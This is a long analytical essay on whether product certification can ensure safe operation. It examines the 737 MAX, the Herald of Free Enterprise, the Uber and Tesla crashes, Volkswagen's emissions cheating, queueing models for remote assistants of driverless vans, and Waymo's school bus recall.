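In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised how far a single activation could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key FAA engineers did not. Those engineers had a safety analysis that described a weaker version of MCAS than the one airlines would fly.

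The FAA had also delegated much of the checking. It doesn't have the staff to examine every drawing and calculation for a new airliner, so the law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) does this. Its members know the aircraft well, and in principle their work leaves the FAA's engineers free to study whatever is new or dangerous. But those engineers depend largely on the manufacturer to tell them which features are new or dangerous. The unit's members also work for managers at Boeing who want the aircraft finished.

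In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had "followed the established certification process", but that limitations in the process had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft types, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. Although the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure on staff in the Boeing unit, the Inspector General was not confident that the agency could identify future high-risk problems there. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations.

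The certificate relied on a false assumption about how pilots would react, which is a condition of use. The case therefore supports the same premise as Warsaw, but it provides little evidence about airlines. Indonesia's investigators criticised how Lion Air handled a similar fault on the aircraft's previous flight, but the danger did not depend on either airline operating recklessly. The commercial pressure fell mainly on the manufacturer. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new in the cockpit.

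### The Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987

The Herald of Free Enterprise was a British ferry with a vehicle deck running from bow to stern and large doors at each end. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized within minutes of leaving the harbour. The British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives 193 deaths, of which the formal investigation had confirmed 188. Mr Justice Sheen led that investigation and published his report the same year.

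The doors had to keep the sea off the vehicle deck, where a layer of moving water can quickly make a ship unstable. They could do this, and closing them took less than three minutes, but nobody closed them that evening. The assistant bosun, whose job it was, had fallen asleep in his cabin. The bosun was nearby but did not consider the doors part of his duties. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure they were secure, left the deck believing the assistant bosun was on his way. The master couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no light to show whether they were closed. Under the ship's standing orders, he could assume the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem.

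Sheen traced several of these conditions to the operator, Townsend Car Ferries. It had built the ship for the route from Dover to Calais. On the longer Zeebrugge route it employed one fewer deck officer, even though the crew there had to fill ballast tanks at high tide to lower the bow so that the ramp could reach the upper vehicle deck. An officer could have stayed to watch the doors close, but officers felt under pressure to leave as soon as loading finished. In August 1986, the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge, who expected ships to sail fifteen minutes early, had told staff in a memo to put pressure on any first officer who was too slow.

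Managers had also received warnings. In October 1983 a sister ship had left Dover with its bow and stern doors open after an assistant bosun fell asleep. Sheen heard of at least five occasions when a company ship had gone to sea with its doors open. In June 1985 the master of the same sister ship asked for indicator lights on the bridge. The request circulated among managers ashore, who replied sarcastically. One asked whether officers needed a light to know that a crewman was awake and sober. The company fitted lights to its remaining ships of the class within days of the disaster.

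Sheen found serious negligence by the master, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, but he placed the underlying faults higher up, in a company he described as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. An international code on ship management followed.

Of the four accidents, this one most clearly supports the two premises about operators. After the ship entered service, the company chose the route, the number of officers and the timetable, and the wish to leave early discouraged the one check that would have caught the open doors. The accident also resembles the drift Rasmussen described, since each departure that ended safely made the next one seem normal. The certificate rested on the reasonable assumption that a ship at sea had its doors shut, but ensuring this depended on the routines of a company that had stopped checking.

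### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if needed.

Nobody had certified this driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the United States had no federal safety standard for such systems. The Volvo had to meet the ordinary federal standards, which don't cover automated driving. Arizona did not require an application to test such a system with a person in the car. The crash can therefore show how a company's decisions about matters other than the equipment shape the safety of a service, but not how a certificate fails.

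Uber's system had to follow a mapped route, obey traffic lights and avoid other road users. It behaved as Uber had designed it, but the design had serious gaps. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified the woman in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before responding. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to reduce the impact. Otherwise it relied on the safety driver.

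The Volvo had its own warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. The table combines Volvo's results with the recorded events.

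| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the woman |
| 2.5 | *Volvo's warning would have sounded* |
| 1.4 | *Volvo's emergency braking would have begun* |
| 1.2 | Uber's system registers an emergency and suppresses its response |
| 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Uber's system sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
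| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer |

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least brake.

Uber had made this kind of lapse more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. Uber argued that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also had a camera pointing at each driver, but it rarely looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018,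 it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in this crash. Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

Uber's departments were poorly coordinated. Its training course for safety drivers included motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Yet Uber's software didn't recognise this hazard, and the company then reduced the number of people watching for it.

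The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers weakly and failing to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also named the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention during the drive and kept Volvo's braking switched on. Uber had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own units.

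The crash supports the premise that an operator chooses important conditions of use, including staffing and supervision. It also supports a modified version of the premise about pressure, since the pressure here was to test more cars sooner. Uber was both developing the system and running the cars, so the case isn't evidence of what happens when a separate operator buys a finished product. Better software would also have helped. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

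### The wider record in aviation

Two of the four cases come from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby trace every accident of a modern aircraft to failures in requirements validation, sometimes stemming from wider organisational failure, and none to failures in verification. If they are right, the gap in the four-premise argument accounts for every such accident in the industry with the strictest certification.

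They refer to "extensive historical experience" and "much data", but they cite no survey of accidents. Their only example for the claim is the 737 MAX, which they call typical but egregious. The claim therefore rests mainly on their standing as engineers with decades of work on critical systems. Their experience is some evidence, since they would probably know of a famous crash caused by software that violated its specification. The Warsaw accident also fits the claim, because the braking logic met its requirements and the commission questioned the requirements themselves.

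Taken literally, the claim is too broad. Aircraft also crash because metal cracks or pilots get lost, and the Alaska Airlines 737 whose door plug blew out in January 2024 had left the factory without the bolts that its design required. The claim is plausible for software and control systems, which are presumably what Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind, since they describe verification as mainly code review, analysis and testing.

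Part of the claim is also true by definition. If software met its specification and still contributed to an accident, the fault must lie in the specification or in what people assumed when they wrote it. The informative part is that verification has never failed, which a single counterexample would disprove.

The 737 MAX is an awkward example because its classification depends so much on how an analyst sorts the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's own list of safety requirements for civil aircraft includes the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. A critic could say that this requirement was sound and the MAX broke it, which would be a failure to verify. But Boeing's engineers had rated the hazard below catastrophic, so on paper the rule did not apply. That places the mistake in the hazard analysis, specifically in the assumption about pilots, which seems right to me in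 substance. A proper test of the claim would take all serious accidents involving control systems over some period and have people with no stake in it sort them by rules fixed in advance.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports, like the court reports that Rasmussen used, can't show how often companies operate outside the assumed conditions. These four cases are famous because they ended badly, and investigators don't write long reports on journeys that end safely. Uber's cars had driven the same route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and Townsend's ships had previously sailed with open doors and returned safely.

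One sound example is enough to show that a product can meet its specification while the service around it kills people, and the Herald provides one. But four chosen cases barely support the claim that cost and time pressure generally push operators towards the limits, because that claim is about frequency. Records of ordinary operations would be better evidence, such as a log of when the doors closed on every sailing, including those without incident.

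Hindsight can also distort an investigation. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in 1975 in which people who already knew how an episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't know. An investigator who knows that a ferry capsized will read an old memo about indicator lights differently from the manager who received it among many other requests. Almost any large company has a postponed repair or an ignored complaint in its files, so an investigator who looks hard enough will nearly always find an organisational cause. Engineering X says in a case study of the Herald that lessons remain unlearned despite the public inquiry, and that this is normal when people examine a complex accident "under a different lens". That is a reason to keep studying accidents, but it also means that the causes people find depend partly on who is looking.

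In three of these accidents, somebody had already seen the hazard or was already using the safeguard. The captain had asked for lights nearly two years before the Herald sank, and had described the danger exactly. The sister ship had already sailed with its doors open. Boeing's test pilot had found the slow response catastrophic in 2012, six years before the first crash. Uber had run its cars with two people until a few months before its accident, and competitors still did. The evidence for Warsaw is weaker, because the commission doesn't report any complaints about the landing tables or the braking logic before the accident.

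Even with early warnings, we would want to know how many other safety requests Townsend's managers received, and how many of those concerned dangers that never materialised, before judging how badly they behaved. But these lights were cheap and the failure had already happened, so it is hard to see why the lights should have been a low priority.

The investigators found causes in individuals as well as organisations. The Warsaw commission put the crew first among the causes, and the NTSB put the safety driver first. This makes it less likely that they blamed the companies out of habit. It also means that nobody can cite the reports as clearing the individuals.

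### Whether the 737 MAX was simply certified badly

Someone who trusts certification can blame the MAX accidents on poor work by the certifier. On this reading, the FAA should have learned that MCAS had become more powerful, challenged the assumption about pilots and insisted on a second sensor. Good evidence supports this view. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that failures at the FAA led it to miss the flaws when it certified the aircraft in 2015 and 2016. Even after the crashes, the agency still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated employees and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The eventual fix was also largely a change to the product. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high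 and can't overpower the pilots.

A defender of the systems view can answer that the established process was followed and still produced this result, so more effort within it might not have been enough. To find the flaw, the FAA would also have had to study how ordinary airline crews behave when several alarms sound at once, and to ask whether Boeing's commercial interests were affecting what it disclosed. An authority that did both would be examining much of the socio-technical system, even if it still called this product certification.

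The systems view better explains why the FAA missed the flaw, but the critic is right that a better certificate would probably have prevented the crashes. The MAX therefore shows that a certificate can rest on a false assumption about people. The evidence that an operator can make a well-certified product dangerous comes from the Herald, not the MAX.

Equipment could have partly solved the problem even on the Herald. Before 1987, regulators could have required lights on the bridge to show the master that the doors were open, as they did afterwards. He would still have needed enough time and support from his company to wait until somebody had closed them.

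## How far a specification can restrict the operator

A warning light would have shown the Herald's master that the doors were open, but he could still have sailed. Regulators could have required an interlock that kept the propellers from turning until the doors were shut. Engineers can treat many of the conditions of use that the four-premise argument leaves to the operator in the same way, by writing them into the specification and building a product that stops working, or never starts, when one of them doesn't hold.

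If a product can't run outside the assumed conditions, U, the share of hours it spends outside them, p, is close to zero, whatever the operator prefers. If engineers could build in this restriction for every important condition, a safe product would nearly guarantee a safe service.

### Limits that engineers can build in

A geographic limit compares the vehicle's position with a stored map. Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road, allows hands-free driving only on certain highways, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*. In a driverless van, such a limit would stop the company from choosing where to run its service. A speed limiter cuts engine power at a set speed. European Union law requires one on heavy lorries, set at no more than 90 kilometres per hour, so a haulier can't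 meet a tight schedule by telling its drivers to go faster on the motorway.

An interlock blocks operation until some condition holds. A breath-alcohol interlock stops the engine from starting until the driver gives a clean sample. Many diesel cars won't restart once they run out of the fluid that cleans their exhaust, so owners have to refill it. A maker could use an interlock to keep a driverless van in its depot when a service is overdue or no remote assistant is connected. The company could then no longer postpone the service or send vans out without remote assistance.

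Driver monitoring measures attention, usually by sensing the force of a hand on the steering wheel or by tracking the eyes with a camera. If the driver stops responding, the driving system gives warnings and eventually slows the car or switches itself off. This makes it harder to use a system that needs supervision without supervising it.

Tamper-resistant records can expose an operator's misuse of a product but can't block it. The tachograph in a European lorry, for example, logs speed and driving time in a sealed unit that inspectors can read at the roadside. A haulier can still order a tired driver to keep going, but it can't easily hide the extra driving time.

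All these devices except the records can cause harm by working as intended. A van must reach a safe place before it shuts down, and at Warsaw the lock on the spoilers and reversers delayed braking when the crew needed it. Designers can add an override, but it weakens the limit. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver in Texas who fully pressed the accelerator, overriding the car's Autopilot system, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman.

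### When software does the driving

A specification can control much more when the vehicle is driverless. Police enforce traffic law against human drivers who speed past schools, one driver at a time. If software drives, the maker can specify how the vehicle behaves near schools, and a regulator can treat speeding there as a product fault. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition about alleged speeding of this kind, covering about 1,000 vehicles.

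NHTSA has already taken this approach to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which still requires an attentive driver. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), the agency said the system had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws".

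When software drives the van, a delivery company can no longer push a driver to run a red light to save a late order. It can still accept more orders or employ fewer assistants, so commercial pressure would instead affect the decisions that the software doesn't make.

Software also makes corrections easier to distribute. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls against misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. No retraining campaign could reach that share of drivers. But a company can also use software updates to loosen a limit. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that on 31 December 2022 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed with a Twitter user's suggestion that drivers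 with more than 10,000 miles of Full Self-Driving experience shouldn't get reminders to hold the wheel, and said an update was coming.

### What American vehicle standards have achieved

Rules about products have a strong record in road safety. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study for NHTSA, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019. It put the cost, including extra fuel, at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion excluding the value placed on quality of life.

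The figure comes from a model, because deaths that didn't happen can't be counted. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used the same method for an earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. He took federal records of people who had died in crashes, in vehicles that had many of these technologies, and used NHTSA's published estimates of how well each technology works to calculate how many people would have died without any of them. For instance, if a device halves the risk of death and 100 people who had it died, about 200 would have died without it, so it saved about 100.

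The result depends on those effectiveness estimates, which come from the agency that writes the standards. The total also includes lives saved by equipment that makers fitted voluntarily. Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 lives, or 64%, to the federal standards, but NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000. The 64% is uncertain because some makers may have fitted equipment early in anticipation of a rule, while others might eventually have fitted it without one.

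Much of the gain also depended on how people used the product. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved in the earlier estimate, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Cars had belts long before most people wore them. Simons and colleagues report that use rose from under 15% in 1983 to over 80% in 2007, while states were passing laws requiring it. Belts and electronic stability control produced the largest gains, but stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, works without any action by the driver.

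In the United States, many cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. A built-in limit therefore needs enough political support to withstand opposition from the people it restricts, and a company with 1,000 vans has more influence over lawmakers than a single driver.

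### Tesla Autopilot and the crash at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, and its driver died. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic ahead, but the driver was supposed to supervise it throughout.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes "hard" constraints, which the car enforced, from "soft" ones, which Tesla only communicated to the driver. Autopilot wouldn't engage unless the driver had fastened his seat belt. It limited the cruising speed to 45 miles per hour when it couldn't detect the speed limit, and monitored whether the driver was turning or holding the wheel. One soft constraint was the instruction in the owner's manual to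 use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver.

The crash happened on a road that crossing traffic could enter. The car had the map data to recognise this type of road, but Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot there. The monitoring wasn't strict either. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It showed him seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. Each time, he touched the wheel soon enough to keep Autopilot on, and once he went nearly six minutes between alerts without the system detecting his hands.

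The car did not recognise the lorry crossing its path, and Tesla had not designed it to. NHTSA tested the collision-avoidance systems and found no defect in their design. None of the manufacturers it contacted had designed automatic emergency braking for such crashes at the time. The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable cause, and added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods.

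A better specification could well have helped in this case. If Autopilot had worked only on limited-access roads, the driver would have had to steer for himself on the road where he died. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in such restrictions. Dobbe similarly concludes from the crash that engineers must either make crossing lorries detectable or confine the system to places where missing one can't be dangerous.

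In September 2016, Tesla updated its whole fleet so that automatic steering switched off if the driver ignored three rounds of warnings. It stayed off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Above 45 miles per hour, drivers could still go two or three minutes before the first warning, while a United Nations rule that had not yet taken effect required a warning after 15 seconds. Autopilot also still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

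A driver's attention proved harder to specify than location. The NTSB called force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. The 2023 recall followed a long NHTSA investigation of Autopilot crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA examined 956 crashes, excluded more than half because they lacked data or weren't relevant, and concluded that Tesla's monitoring of drivers was too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave them.

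Four months after announcing the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) adds that at least 20 crashes involved cars that already had the update. Without a crash rate, that count can't show whether the update helped. NHTSA's own testing is more telling. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

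Cameras measure a driver's attention better than steering force does, but people can defeat them too. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners who used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The videos don't show how common this is among millions of cars. The Dutch regulator, which approved the supervised version of Full Self-Driving in April 2026, requires drivers to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch it on. The quiz checks that drivers know the rules, but a driver who passes may still fall asleep.

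Ford's BlueCruise has similar weaknesses. Two crashes involving the system killed three people in 2024, and the NTSB found that its driver monitoring didn't effectively counter distraction, Collision Repair Mag reports. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and set a speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit. Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA. Both statements can be true, because the NTSB was criticising what Ford chose to specify.

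The car in the Williston investigation had stored plenty of data, but investigators had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret it. Records are a much weaker constraint on a company when only that company can read them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The specification at Williston was too weak, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had a strict one and the company cheated on the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an official emissions test. During the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and its steering wheel hardly moves. The software used such signs to detect a test, and only then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide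 had the software.

American law already limited these emissions and banned such "defeat devices", so adding more requirements to the same laboratory test would have achieved little. Regulators needed a test that the software couldn't detect. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the European Union later made on-road testing part of its approval process.

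A dishonest maker could treat a limit on use in the same way, by writing software that enforces the staffing rule during inspections but not on busy days. Unannounced checks on vehicles in service would make this riskier. A maker that also runs the fleet would be most tempted, because it would profit from every extra delivery. A maker that only sells vans has less to gain, but it may still want to please a customer who buys 1,000 of them.

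### An order limiter for the delivery company

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the delivery company's remote assistants from being overloaded. It requires an order limiter that stops vans from starting new trips when requests for help are waiting longer than thirty seconds.

Each van can easily decline a trip, but it lacks the information to determine when it should. In the earlier example, 1,000 vans sent 250 requests an hour, so each van sent one about every four hours, and most would detect a long queue only by getting stuck in it. A single van also has no information about how many orders the company has accepted or how many assistants are working.

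The dispatch system has that information. If the specification covers the dispatch system, the regulator can require it to stop accepting orders before the queue becomes too long. This would directly constrain the operations director, so a specification can restrict business decisions as well as driving decisions.

It would also change what the regulator has to assess. Assessing one van can cover thousands of identical ones, but each company has its own dispatch system and may alter it every week. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) says that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context and should adapt as that context changes. A dispatch system would therefore need continual reassessment.

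Adequate staffing would also be hard to measure. The system can count the assistants who have logged in, but it can't easily detect whether they are trained, rested or also looking after another fleet. A log-in is only a proxy for adequate staffing, as a hand on the wheel is for attention. A manager under pressure could log in two trainees and keep accepting orders. Waiting time is harder to fake because the vans can record it, but it reveals a shortage only after a queue has formed.

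Finally, the delivery company controls the dispatch software and could raise the limit from thirty seconds to three minutes. UN rules on software updates require vehicle makers to check whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, to notify the approval authority. Those rules cover the vehicle, so they wouldn't apply to a setting changed on the delivery company's server.

### A test for any operating choice

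These cases suggest three questions to ask about any choice that a regulator wants to take away from an operator:

1. Can the product sense the choice, or something so closely tied to it that people can't easily fake it?
2. Can the product act on what it senses without creating a worse hazard?
3. Can the company change the rule afterwards?

The first two questions correspond to the feedback and means of action that Leveson requires of any controller. The third concerns who sets the controller's goal. A built-in limit is strong when the answer is yes to the first two and no to the third. The table shows the results of this test for the delivery company, assuming that only the maker can update the vans.

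| Operating choice | Can the product sense it? | Can it act? | Can the company change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving outside the permitted area | Yes, from its position and a map | Yes, by stopping safely before the boundary | No |
| Driving too fast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Postponing a service | Partly: distance and date, but not the quality of the work | Yes, by staying in the depot | No, though a mechanic might reset the counter |
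| Employing too few assistants | Only through the dispatch system, which counts log-ins | Yes, by starting no new trips | Yes, if the limit is in its own software |
| Accepting too many orders | Only through the dispatch system | Yes, by closing the order book | Yes, for the same reason |
| Cutting the training budget | No | No | There is no built-in rule to change |

If the same company makes and operates the product, several answers in the last column change from no to yes. A regulator can change them back by requiring approval for every change and checking the software in use. For the order limiter, the regulator would have to approve the company's staffing assumptions and inspect its control room, and do both again whenever the business changed. It would then be supervising the operator, even if it still called the document it issued a product certificate.

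## Risks that appear only in a fleet

The order limiter controls a queue, and a long queue forms only when many vans share the same assistants. A regulator who tests one van will not see this queue. A fleet can increase danger through total exposure, shared faults or overload, and each needs a different remedy.

A fleet's expected harm is the risk per trip multiplied by the number of trips. Suppose one delivery in a million injures somebody and each van makes 30 deliveries a day. With 10 vans, the company would injure someone about once every nine years. With 1,000 vans, it would injure someone about once every 33 days, although no single trip is more dangerous. Whether the city is worse off depends on what the vans replace. If they replace human drivers who injured more people per delivery, total injuries fall as the fleet grows.

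A shared fault is one error that every vehicle repeats because they all run the same software. Suppose each of 1,000 vans has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the vans fail independently, about one fails on an average day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly one in ten million. If a single software error causes all the failures, no vans fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them fail on the remaining day. Both cases average one failure a day. A city can cope with one badly stopped van a day, but 1,000 at once could block ambulances.

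Overload happens when vehicles compete for something limited, such as remote assistants, kerb space or room in a narrow street. Each extra trip then makes the others riskier, so total harm grows faster than the number of trips. In the notation used earlier, the conditions of use, u, now depend on how many trips the company runs.

Product certification works best for shared faults, because an error found in one van is present in all of them, although each software update can introduce a new one. A regulator can limit total exposure by capping the number of vehicles or by lowering the accepted risk per trip as the fleet grows. Overload is harder to certify against because it isn't a property of the van.

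### How a small rise in orders can swamp the assistants

Suppose the delivery company grows to 2,000 vans, which together send 500 requests for help an hour. There are 20 assistants on shift, and each takes two minutes on average to deal with a request, so together they can handle 600 an hour. Queues form even though the average load is below capacity, because requests come in bursts and some take longer than others.

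The standard model of such a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/c, assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, that handling times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) and that c assistants serve a single queue. It gives this result:

Mean wait = C / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number that one assistant can handle per hour, so cμ − λ is the spare capacity. C is the probability that a new request finds every assistant busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out its formula for telephone exchanges. With a = λ/μ, it is:

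C = A / (A + S), where A = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for k from 0 to c − 1.

At 500 requests an hour, C is 0.34 and the spare capacity is 100 requests an hour, so the mean wait is 0.0034 hours, or 12 seconds. The table shows what happens if orders and requests increase while staffing stays the same.

| Requests per hour | Assistants' time in use | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
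|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83% | 12 seconds | 15% |
| 550 (10% more) | 92% | 44 seconds | 41% |
| 575 (15% more) | 96% | 1.9 minutes | 64% |
| 600 (20% more) | 100% | No stable value | No stable value |

A 15% rise in orders makes the average wait about nine times as long, because spare capacity falls from 100 requests an hour to 25. A 20% rise leaves no spare capacity, so the queue tends to keep growing for as long as the load lasts, even though every van still meets its specification.

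Three more assistants would bring the wait at 575 requests an hour back below 12 seconds. Ten assistants handling 250 requests an hour would be just as busy as 20 handling 500, but the average wait would be longer, at 35 seconds, because a small team absorbs bursts less well. A large company can therefore answer its vans faster than a small one if it hires in proportion to its orders, but danger arises if its orders grow faster than its staff.

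The model's weakest assumption is that requests arrive independently. A storm or a power cut makes many vans request help at the same moment. If the service that receives 500 requests an hour got 300 extra at once, the next van to request help would wait about half an hour, and the backlog would take about three hours to clear. Vans stopped in the road could also block others, which would then request help too.

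### Waymo and school buses

Waymo is by far the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so it makes all the decisions that a van maker and a delivery company would split. Because NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles, outsiders can't check Waymo's cars against a certified specification. A product fault here therefore means driving behaviour that was plainly wrong or that Waymo issued a recall to fix.

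In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from delaying priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software could wrongly treat a waiting car as being in a bus's way and make it drive on. All 3,067 recalled cars had this software.

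This shared fault resembled the component interaction accidents that Leveson describes, because the old feature had caused no such trouble until the prediction method changed. The fleet's high mileage helped reveal it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a bus, close to children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

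The Austin school district's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times between the start of the school year and 20 November, or 1.5 times a week. In one case, a student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing its fix until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software.

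The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about eight hours a day, when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo announced a recall in December, but its cars would remain on the roads, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025). Keeping them there was a company decision that better software would have made unnecessary, but no test of a car could have settled it.

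The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The account doesn't mention a queue or a rushed answer, so this looks like one person's mistake rather than a result of overload.

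In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars and has reached no finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

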